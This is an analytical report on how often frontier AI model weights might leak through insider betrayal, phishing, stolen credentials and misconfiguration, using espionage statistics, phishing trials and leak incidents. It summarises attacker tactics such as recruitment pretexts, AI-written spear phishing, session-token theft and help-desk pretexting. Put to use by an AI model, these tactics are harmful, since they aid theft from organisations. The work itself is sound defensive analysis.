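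One bias instead inflates the count, because the database includes people who tried to spy and failed. The authorities intercepted 39% of those who began in the 1980s and 28% of those who began later before they could pass anything on, so a count of successful spies would be lower by roughly those shares. However, the government has ways of intercepting spies that a company lacks. The FBI watches the entrances of foreign embassies, where many volunteers first make contact, and its undercover agents pose as buyers.

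Many cleared people also have access to little that a foreign government badly wants, and counting them makes the rate of spying look low. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists 4.24 million people as eligible for classified information in October 2019, but only 2.95 million of them had access to any. About 1.38 million were eligible at the Top Secret level.

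These figures suggest, though only roughly, that people with more valuable access are more likely to spy. Of the 37 cleared people who began spying after 1990, 26 held Top Secret clearances. If the number of people cleared at each level was about the same throughout as in 2019, the annual rate was 0.72 per million for people with Top Secret clearances and 0.15 per million for those with lower ones. Foreign services may concentrate on people with better access, or people who already want to spy may seek it out. Either way, people with access to an AI laboratory's weights are more like the Top Secret group than like the average cleared employee, and may well be more valuable to a thief than most of that group.

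The records also have a gap for leaks to the press. Quist thought counting them might raise the rate tenfold or even a hundredfold, and noted that the government seemed to punish few leakers. Herbig includes only seven disclosures to the American public since 1990, usually made through journalists. These are the cases that prosecutors pursued, and prosecutors became much more willing to pursue such cases after 2009.

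The omission matters for choosing a realistic value of p. Several earlier examples used a per-holder rate of 0.1% a year, or 1,000 per million, which is more than 40 times the highest rate in the table above. Spying for foreign governments, at the rates seen among cleared Americans, cannot plausibly explain a rate that high by itself. Stolen logins and mistakes would have to account for the rest, unless employees published weights about as readily as Washington officials leak information to reporters.

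### When trusted people turn

About two-thirds of the 209 offenders Herbig studied already held a clearance when they began spying. Of the 62 who had none, 21 relied on an accomplice with access and 16 passed on unclassified information, so people who started spying and then obtained their own access seem to have been a minority.

That minority did a great deal of harm. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence had recruited in graduate school, befriended and recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, in the mid-1980s. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top specialist on Cuba and reported to Havana for about 17 years. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers before he had access to secrets, and told him to look for a job that would give him access.

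Of the spies who began after 1990, 59% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 who did not, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. About half of the post-1990 spies were 40 or older when they began. Money was their most common motive, at 28%, down from 45% in the 1980s, followed by divided loyalties at 22%. Sixty-eight percent received no payment.

Personal crises often came shortly before the spying. Across all three periods, a third of the offenders reportedly had trouble with debt, and others were going through a divorce or a dispute at work. These figures are incomplete because they come mainly from published accounts, not interviews. A Lockheed engineer, angry about his retirement terms, left in 1989 with classified Navy documents and later offered them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. A researcher who leaves an AI laboratory with weights on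 a laptop would pose a similar risk but would not appear on a list of people with current access.

Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defense contractor with a Top Secret clearance, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers. She asked for help with her research, and he sent her answers that contained classified information. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he gave a masculine version of her name on the form. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of more than seven years. Prosecutors never charged the student, and it remains unclear whether she was working for anyone. The relationship began after Bishop was hired, so no check at hiring could have found it.

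RAND adds that an employee doesn't have to know whom they are helping. A recruiter can pretend to represent almost anyone and can choose a cause that suits the target. For example, the recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would help slow it down. A first payment can look like a fee for trying out a new product, and the recruiter can then use some small violation to blackmail the employee into a larger one. FBI stings show that impersonation can work well even on trained people. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, accepted an offer within hours of receiving a letter from "Vladimir," a Russian the FBI had invented.

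A laboratory that vets people only when it hires them misses much of the risk. If one in five eventual thieves had already decided to steal when they applied, a perfect hiring check would remove only 20% of the insider risk. The rest builds up with each year of employment. At a rate of 10 per million people per year, 1,000 people who stay for ten years have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one insider leak, and a hiring check is a poor predictor of what they will do in the later years. The US government has moved towards continuous vetting, which uses automated alerts about people who already hold clearances. GAO describes two such systems that agencies now use. These systems can detect an arrest or a growing debt, but they would be less likely to detect a sincere change of political opinion.

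### Evidence from companies

Companies have no equivalent of the clearance system, so nobody has a reliable headcount for calculating their rate of insider cases. However, a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study, which Herbig summarizes, compared the behavior of spies with that of employees who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. In most cases, stressful events, including discipline at work, made the act more likely. There were often signs of trouble beforehand, but many organizations missed or ignored broken rules. Weak access controls made both kinds of crime easier.

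Warning signs found in known offenders are hard to use for screening other employees. Suppose 10 in a million employees steal something each year, and a sign appears in 90% of future thieves and 5% of everyone else. Among a million employees, the sign would appear in nine thieves and about 50,000 innocent people, so a security team would investigate more than 5,000 people for each thief it found. This is a reason to monitor what people do with the weights, since unusual copying is much rarer than unhappiness among employees.

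Carnegie Mellon University's case collection has the same detection problem as the spy database. According to the university's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), the collection covers US incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and excludes cases that were dismissed or settled privately. It therefore also omits thefts where the company quietly fired the thief to avoid bad publicity.

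A British survey by the accounting firm PwC gives a rare comparison between employers of different sizes. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a paper from CPNI, the UK government's infrastructure security center, reproduces the survey's figures. The last column below is calculated from the small firms' results, assuming that every small firm had 49 staff, every large one had 250, and each employee carried the same independent risk.

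| Incident | Small organizations (under 50 staff) | Large organizations (over 250 staff) | Large organizations, if risk per person were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of confidential information | 12% | 31% | 48% |
| Loss or leakage of confidential information | 17% | 49% | 61% |
| Unauthorized access | 35% | 66% | 89% |

The assumed sizes make the last column as low as possible, because most small firms have fewer than 49 staff and many large ones have thousands. Even so, large organizations reported fewer incidents than a constant risk per person would predict. This is some evidence against the idea that each employee becomes riskier as an organization grows. But large organizations may miss more incidents, and differences between firms would flatten the curve even if size didn't affect anyone's behavior. The incidents also include mistakes and minor misuse, which may grow with size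 differently from the theft of a company's most valuable file.

Prosecutions provide better-proven cases but even less evidence of how common insider spying and theft are. The Google engineer who took the chip-design documents has since been convicted of stealing AI secrets for China, so an insider at a leading AI company did do what security staff feared. RAND also lists a Motorola software engineer, accused of sending confidential material to China, as an example of an attacker placing a candidate in a company. Herbig found that prosecutions for economic espionage and breaches of export controls had both risen notably since 2008, but such changes are hard to interpret because they partly reflect what prosecutors choose to pursue.

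The small number of known cases at AI companies is weak evidence that insider theft is rare there, because the industry is too young and too small for even a record of no thefts to rule out a much higher rate than the government's. Suppose the leading laboratories had a total of 5,000 effective holders for three years, and none of them stole any weights. By a standard statistical rule, the highest theft rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of person-years. For 15,000 person-years, that is 200 per million per year, nearly 90 times the Defense Department's recorded rate.

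### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in a conference room that its executives used. On October 13 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of installing it. Based on the account in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the discovery, the arrest and the charge are established, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation that the engineer planted the device, hidden in toilet paper.

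A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and the likely attendees of meetings with Saudi ministers. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The engineer's lawyers did not respond to AsiaOne's request for comment. The reported allegations do not include taking model weights, though a microphone might pick up technical ideas or details of the company's security.

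According to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers think the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The allegation about the search tool, if true, supports their view. An employee with broad access once had to know where to look, but an AI tool can now search a company's documents in minutes. Each insider can therefore do more harm, even if the number of insiders stays the same.

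In November, AsiaOne reported that some OpenAI employees had warned about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The report relies on five unnamed people, who said that staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They also described a single large code store where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

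OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the program is working. It said the shared store does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. One unnamed source agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before it disclosed the device. The warnings are therefore evidence of how widely OpenAI shared its technical knowledge in the past, but they don't establish that many employees could copy its weights.

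### Whether government rates apply to AI companies

Several differences suggest a higher rate at AI companies. Government agencies investigate people before giving them access, some use polygraph tests, and they have counterintelligence services. Gekker and colleagues' priorities for the field include vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI and sharing classified threat intelligence with laboratories, which suggests that laboratories have too little of both. The government figures also cover US citizens, whereas AI companies hire from all over the world, and some of their staff have relatives within reach of a hostile government. RAND notes that such governments can threaten or arrest a target's family. Even a loyal employee may give in to such pressure.

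Demand for a leading model's weights is probably higher too, because they would interest several governments as well as rival companies. American spying fell after the Cold War, which suggests that the number of spies depends partly on demand. Laboratories also employ people with strong and conflicting views about how AI should develop, and some of them might see publishing the weights as a duty.

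On the other hand, a laboratory has far fewer people to watch than a government with 4 million cleared staff. Many of its employees are well paid, which should reduce the temptation for anyone in debt, though most of Herbig's recent offenders received no money. Weights are also harder to take than most secrets. Hoffman wrote down submarine secrets from memory, and an Air Force computer engineer sold the FBI two thumb drives of satellite data for $5,000. A thief who wants the weights has to copy more than a terabyte from a system that may log the transfer, limit its speed or require a colleague's approval. A government rate measures how often people betray their employer, and good technical controls can stop many of those people.

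A laboratory could reasonably start by assuming about 10 betrayals per million holders per year, then should test its plans against much higher rates. The starting rate is within the range for government spies if the authorities catch between a tenth and a third of them. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier had 330 effective holders, of whom at most 280 were people.

| Assumed rate of betrayal | Basis | Annual chance of at least one among 280 people |
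|---|---|---|
| 10 per million | Government spies, allowing for those never caught | 0.3% |
| 100 per million | Quist's lower guess with press leaks included, read as an annual rate | 2.8% |
| 1,000 per million | Quist's higher guess, read the same way | 24% |

Except at the highest of these rates, halving the number of people with access would roughly halve the risk of betrayal. But the rate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and a laboratory is unlikely to cut the number of people with access by nearly that much.

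## Field experiments on phishing and stolen credentials

Loyal employees can also expose the weights, for example by typing a password into a fake login page. Researchers can measure this part of the per-holder rate much more directly than betrayal, because they can send staff harmless imitations of an attack and count how many respond. The usual attack is phishing, in which the attacker sends an email that looks routine and asks the recipient to follow a link, open a file or enter a password.

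### Two trials at large employers

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a company with more than 56,000 staff. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. The emails were generic, such as a warning that a password was about to expire. On average, 5.7% of the emails led to a click and 4.1% to a "dangerous action", such as entering a password. By the end, 32% of the employees had clicked at least once and 25% had taken a dangerous action.

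The second trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent 19,789 employees a simulated phishing email each month for eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). They used ten lures in all, and the share of employees who fell for an email varied greatly with the lure.

| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked |
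|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% |
| Enrollment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

In the first month 9.7% of the staff clicked. After eight months, 56% had done so at least once.

These totals allow a rough test of whether a few careless people account for most of the clicks. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 37% of the company's staff and 65% of the hospital's would have clicked at least once. The actual shares were lower because some people clicked repeatedly, including one hospital employee who fell for every email. But the differences are modest, and hundreds of hospital employees clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven. A laboratory therefore can't expect to remove most of this risk by finding a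 careless minority.

Training didn't help much either. In the company trial, half the staff saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, possibly because the page made some people feel protected by the company. At the hospital, training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that employees who had recently taken the annual security course did any better.

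Warnings worked much better. In the company trial, a short notice above the email saying it looked suspicious cut clicks by 64%, and a more detailed notice did about as well. However, the company knew which emails were fake because it had sent them, while a real filter would miss some attacks.

### AI-written messages aimed at one person

Someone trying to steal model weights would probably use spear phishing, writing a different message for each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while personalized emails got 54%, whether human experts or an AI system wrote them. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ from these by as much as 20 points. A 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability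 to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, gives the same rates, so the AI models in the experiment are at least two years old.

A much larger trial gave lower figures. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a short profile from the results and tailored a message to that profile.

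| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalized, AI-written | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, human-written | 100 | 24.2% |

The AI-written personalized emails cost about three cents each. A senior researcher wrote the human-written ones, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. Seven minutes of a researcher's time per target would not deter a state agency with a budget of millions, so cheap AI personalization probably helps amateurs and small criminal groups most.

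The 10% figure is best read as a lower limit, because the university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware. Better models might close some of the gap with human writers, but few researchers send such emails to real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, asked participants to rate how suspicious AI-written messages seemed, because attacking people directly raised ethical concerns. Those ratings are hard to convert into a click rate.

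### How many recipients an attacker needs

The formula for independent holders also gives the phishing risk for a whole workforce when p is the click rate and n is the number of recipients.

| Click rate | Example | Recipients for even odds of a click | Recipients for a 95% chance | Chance with 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Least effective hospital lure | 38 | 164 | 84% |
| 5% | Roughly the company average | 14 | 59 | 99.4% |
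| 10% | AI-written, personalized | 7 | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 24.2% | Human-written, personalized | 3 | 11 | over 99.9% |
| 54% | Heiding and colleagues' AI emails | 1 | 4 | over 99.9% |

At a click rate of 5%, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of at least one click from practically 100% to 99.4%. A laboratory would have to cut the number to 13 to bring the chance below 50%. These figures assume that each person receives only one email. If 13 people each received eight, as the company's staff did, someone would almost certainly click.

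Recipients' clicks are not fully independent, because everyone receives the same lure and it may be a bad one. An attacker who picked one of the ten hospital lures at random and sent it to 14 people would have about a 71% chance of at least one click, rather than the 85% calculated from the average click rate. The chance of at least one click therefore rises more slowly with the number of recipients, but only for an attacker who can't tell a good lure from a bad one or doesn't try again.

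### From a click to a leak

Almost any organization of moderate size should therefore expect someone to click. But most clicks do not lead to a serious breach. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that clicking a link is often not enough to compromise a system, because modern software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. An intruder who wants model weights must complete several more steps. The first two probabilities below are close to the results of the company trial, and the other three are invented.

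| Step | Assumed chance of success |
|---|---|
| The recipient clicks | 5% |
| The recipient enters a working password | 70% |
| The intruder gets past the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone | 20% |
| The intruder gets from that account to a machine that can read the weights | 10% |
| The intruder copies the weights out before anyone stops the transfer | 5% |

Multiplying the first three gives a 0.7% chance that any one recipient provides a working login. Multiplying all five gives a 0.0035% chance of a leak per recipient for each such email.

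How the total risk grows then depends on the last two steps. Each stolen login might give the intruder a new chance to get past the internal defenses, perhaps because different accounts lead to different machines. Or the defenses might stop either everyone or no one. An output limit, for example, works equally well whichever login the intruder has.

| Holders who receive the email | At least one click | At least one stolen login that works | Leak, if each login gives a fresh chance | Leak, if the defenses stop everyone or no one |
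|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6.8% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.4% | 0.50% |

Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100 barely affects the chance of a click, but it lowers the chance of a leak by half in one case and by nine-tenths in the other. Judging by click rates alone would therefore greatly understate the value of limiting access.

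An intruder can start by phishing an employee who has no access to the weights, then work towards someone who does. If that is easy, the risk grows with the size of the whole workforce, and shortening the access list helps much less. Czybik and colleagues recommend dividing the network into separate parts and giving each account as few permissions as possible, which both make it harder for an intruder to move from one employee to another.

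### What hardware keys change

A laboratory can probably reduce the risk most cheaply at the login check. Many companies ask for a password and a one-time code, but a fake website can ask for both and pass them on to the real one within seconds. A hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, produces a cryptographic proof that the user is dealing with the genuine site. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard for these keys, an attacker who captures the key's response cannot reuse it to impersonate the user.

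The best-known evidence comes from Google, which began requiring security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 the company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since then. That is about 128,000 person-years without a known case. The highest rate consistent with that record, by the rule used earlier for insider theft, is about 24 phished accounts per million people per year.

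Google was reporting on itself, with no comparison group, and its statement covers only the takeovers it noticed. It also gave no figure for the period before it introduced the keys, so we can't tell how much the keys reduced the rate. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with a large remaining risk from fake login pages, given how readily staff elsewhere click on phishing links. Ho and colleagues also think that hardware keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, would probably be a better use of money than training.

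Suppose keys reduce an attacker's chance of getting past the login check from 20% to 0.1%. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one usable stolen login falls from 99.9% to 3.4%. With 100 holders who all use keys, it is 0.35%. Risk is again roughly proportional to the number of holders, so reducing that number still helps, but there is much less risk left to remove. In this example, giving keys to all 1,000 holders reduces risk more than cutting the number of holders to 100 without keys, which would leave a 50% chance of at least one usable stolen login.

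Security keys do not protect every account with access to the weights. Service accounts can't use them, and hosting partners may have weaker rules. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, a yearly study of data breaches, found that only 23% of outside suppliers had completely fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. A developer that gives all its own staff keys may still have a partner where a stolen password is enough to log in.

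### What attackers do instead

Verizon's data also show how often attackers rely on logins. The study covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, but the percentages below exclude those caused by mistakes or insider misuse.

| First step in the breach | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% |
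| Pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story, often by phone) | 6% |

The share for stolen credentials was 22% a year earlier. Part of the drop occurred because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Without that change, the new figure would have been 16%. Stolen credentials were involved at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method on this list. Most of these breaches had nothing to do with AI, and nearly half involved ransomware, so the shares could be quite different for a state trying to steal weights.

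About 35% of the breaches began with phishing, stolen credentials or pretexting. Roughly this share of the risk could grow with the number of people who have logins. Another 31% began with a software flaw, and that risk depends more on how many systems an organization runs and how quickly it patches them.

When employees log in with hardware keys, an attacker can try to steal a session token instead. This is a small file that the browser stores after a successful login to keep the user logged in. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a blog post from a security vendor, a stolen token lets an attacker skip the login. Malicious software on an employee's computer can collect these tokens. Hardware keys don't prevent this, but requiring users to log in every hour, as Anthropic does, limits the damage.

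Attackers can also persuade someone to let them in. The criminal groups Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters often use pretexting by phone, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A caller might claim to be an engineer who has lost a security key and ask the help desk to register a new one. Verizon notes that live conversations require different defensive rules and training from email. In simulated attacks, voice and text messages had a median success rate 40% higher than email.

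In attacks through the help desk, each new holder is another person a caller can impersonate, but the help desk, rather than the holder, makes the mistake. A laboratory could prevent most of these attacks, however many holders it has, by requiring holders to replace lost keys in person.

### When a report beats a click

An attack sent to more people also has more people who might notice and report it. Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over the 15 months, participants reported the fake emails 11,035 times and clicked on them 6,680 times. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fake emails they received, which is encouraging for an AI laboratory.

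In the last five months, the researchers also used the reports to find 252 large, real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout. An automated system handled most of the reports, leaving the company's IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

Reporting a phishing email can't reliably prevent the first click in a large group, because someone may click within seconds. But a report within half an hour could still stop a leak of model weights, even if it comes too late to save a password, because a file the size of Kimi K3 takes hours to copy even over a fast connection. The security team would need to quickly find everyone who received the email and block any stolen logins.

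Suppose one report is enough to stop the attack if it arrives in time. The table uses the company's average rates of 5.7% for clicks and 9.4% for reports, and assumes that nobody both clicks and reports.

| Recipients of the same email | At least one click | At least one click and no report at all | At least one click and no report within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 37% | 18% | 29% |
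| 20 | 69% | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.7% | under 0.01% | 3.6% |

If a report at any time is soon enough to stop the attack, the attacker's chances are best with eight recipients. If only reports within 30 minutes count, the best number is about 17. In both cases, adding more recipients lowers the attacker's chances, because the added risk of a report outweighs the added chance of a click.

A larger workforce does not by itself lower the risk, because the attacker chooses how many people to email. Someone attacking a laboratory with 1,000 holders could email only eight of them. If the attacker stops after that one email, the other 992 make no difference, so the risk levels off at 18% instead of falling as the number of holders grows. If the first email fails, the attacker can send a different one to another eight holders, and a larger laboratory has more groups of eight to try.

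Personalized emails further weaken collective detection, because a report of one message may not expose the others. In the German trial, the university's commercial security filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Czybik and colleagues point out that the repeated sender names would have exposed their campaign once someone noticed the pattern. A careful attacker would use a new name and web address for each target, which would cost more but leave each recipient to detect the attack alone.

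## Incident records of misconfiguration and surplus copies

In each of the two best-known leaks of a leading model's weights, the developer had sent copies to outsiders it trusted, and somebody passed one on. Neither leak involved phishing or any other attack on the developer.

### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and said it would grant researchers access to the weights case by case under a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The leaked copy seems to have come from an approved recipient. Analytics India Magazine reported that the files still contained an identifying code meant for tracing leakers, and that Meta had apparently taken no action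 in the first few days.

The number of people who had the weights by then is not public. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta for it in a June 2023 letter (US Senate, 2023), but Meta doesn't seem to have published an answer. In July 2023 Meta reported more than 100,000 requests, but that figure covers several months and doesn't show how many it approved. For an earlier model, OPT-175B, Meta (2022) screened every request by hand and approved 668 recipients in under three months, or roughly 55 to 85 a week. As a rough estimate, fewer than 100 recipients would have had LLaMA when it leaked if Meta had approved requests at the same pace, though demand for LLaMA was much greater.

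Even if Meta approved far more people than that, one leak in a week implies a high rate per recipient.

| Recipients when LLaMA leaked | Recipient-years before the leak | Implied leaks per recipient per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 0.005 |

The lowest of these rates is about 500 times the starting point suggested earlier for betrayal by trusted staff, which was 10 per million. A single early leak may be bad luck. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be about twenty times lower, but that would still be more than 25 times the starting point. The estimate also has the same bias as Grimes's scandals, since people study LLaMA's release because it leaked.

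In the second leak, far fewer recipients had access to the model. In late January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had trained it to start working with "a few selected customers". The leaked copy was watermarked and quantized, meaning compressed by storing each weight less precisely.

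Identifying marks prevented neither leak, perhaps because the leakers expected little punishment. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". Meta released LLaMA's successor for free four months after the leak. Someone with access to a closely guarded model would have much more to lose, so LLaMA's leak rate is probably far too high to apply to a laboratory's own staff or a cloud company's technicians. The files were also easier to share than those of a current frontier model. At sixteen bits per weight, all four LLaMA models together would take up about 236 gigabytes, less than a sixth of the size of Kimi K3.

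These cases suggest that the number of authorized recipients is a poor predictor of leaks by itself. Mistral's model leaked although only a few customers had it, while OPT-175B went to 668 recipients and is not among the leaks that RAND cites. RAND counts only models that were among the most capable of their time, however, so it might have left out a leak of OPT-175B. How much a recipient stands to lose by leaking and how much others want the model may matter more.

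### Leaks, thefts and unauthorized use

LLaMA and Mistral's model are the "one, arguably two" irreversible leaks in RAND's count. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if theft means taking weights from a developer that was trying to keep them. Meta and Mistral had shared the weights, and the leakers broke the terms on which they had received them. Anyone planning to share weights with partners should count both cases, because the result was the same as in a theft.

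Smaller developers have also lost control of their models. Anlatan, the company behind the writing and image service NovelAI, told GitHub in a takedown notice that a user was distributing its model and development code. It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user doing so. Anlatan didn't explain in the notice how the user got the files.

News reports also use "theft" for cases in which no one obtains the weights. In OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), the alleged theft was the use of networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities from its answers. The people who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 likewise could use the model but did not get its weights. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web.

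Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. Commenting on the case, David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that each addition to this group made unauthorized access more likely. That is plausible in general, but a shorter customer list might not have stopped these intruders. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors and guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor.

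The October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI came closer to a theft of weights, since the intruder reached incomplete models in some customers' accounts. It is unclear from public accounts whether the intruder copied the models or whether they would run. Stealing models may not have been the aim, since the company links the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

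### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five leading companies each went three years without a known theft of weights, for a total of 15 company-years. If thefts happen at random and would average m over that period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 3. This is why the rule of three, used earlier for insider theft, divides 3 by the years of exposure. Here it gives an upper limit of 0.2 thefts per company per year at 95% confidence, or roughly a 20% yearly risk for each company. At that limit, the five companies together would average one theft a year and still have a 5% chance of going three years without one.

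Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 company-years without a theft, which is 60 years for five companies. Security at these companies will have changed greatly long before then.

The calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only some thefts become public, the same clean record is consistent with much higher theft rates.

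| Share of thefts that become public | Highest rate consistent with 15 clean company-years | Yearly chance of at least one theft at a company |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 per company per year | 18% |
| One in three | 0.6 | 45% |
| One in ten | 2 | 86% |

Delays in disclosure have a similar effect. If a theft typically takes two years to become public, the latest two years of each company's record provide almost no evidence, and only five of the 15 company-years count. The limit is then 0.6 even if every theft eventually becomes public. Fireworks took about a month to correct its first report of a breach, even though it was already investigating.

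A record with no leaks can still be evidence against the most pessimistic assumptions. The hypothetical laboratory with 330 effective holders, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a leak, has a 28% yearly risk. Five such laboratories would have only a 0.7% chance of going three years without a leak. But if one leak in three becomes public, the chance of no publicly known leaks rises to 19%, which is too high to rule out those assumptions.

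### Data left open by mistake

Misconfiguration is better documented than theft, because people who find exposed data often publish what they found. In 2023 the security firm Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data while sharing open-source material on GitHub. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz doesn't list the weights of any secret model among the contents, but 38 terabytes is enough to hold 24 copies of Kimi K3's weights.

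A single link, created to let the public download some image-recognition models, exposed the entire storage account, as iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* explains. The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and would have expired in October 2021, but someone renewed it for another thirty years, according to BornCity's *Data leak*. Nobody noticed the mistake at the renewal, and the data stayed open for about three years.

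Leading AI laboratories make mistakes of this kind too. Details of Mythos first became public because Anthropic had left them in an openly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. In March 2026, the company accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through what the OECD calls a packaging error. Neither mistake exposed weights, but both happened at a company with strong reasons to keep its unreleased work private, and neither required an attacker to deceive anyone or break in.

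People also publish keys by accident. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key in code on GitHub. The key gave access to language models that seemed to have been custom-made for internal data from Musk's companies. Here again, the key allowed people to query the models but not to obtain the weights. An employee could publish a key to the storage holding the weights in the same way, which would be far more serious.

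Surplus copies of keys can let one exposure lead to another. Cursor, a coding company, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. David reports that those records contained other login credentials that nobody had removed. According to Cursor, these led to a tampered software extension, which its marketplace served for about 11 hours. A laboratory that tracks its weights carefully could still lose them through a password left in an old log file.

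### People, copies or systems?

These cases aren't enough to estimate a rate, and no public data seem to relate such exposures to the number of employees, copies or systems an organization has. The cases do suggest counting links, copies and accounts. The Microsoft exposure depended on how one storage account was set up and on what else people had put in it. More employees would have made a similar mistake more likely only if they had created more links, copies or accounts.

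Suppose each separately managed storage system has a 0.5% yearly chance of a mistake that exposes the weights, and each surplus copy outside those systems has a 0.1% chance. These rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Systems | Surplus copies | Expected exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers share one store | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 researchers share one store | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 100 researchers share ten stores, each with its own managers | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
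| 100 researchers share one store and each keep a copy | 1 | 100 | 0.105 |
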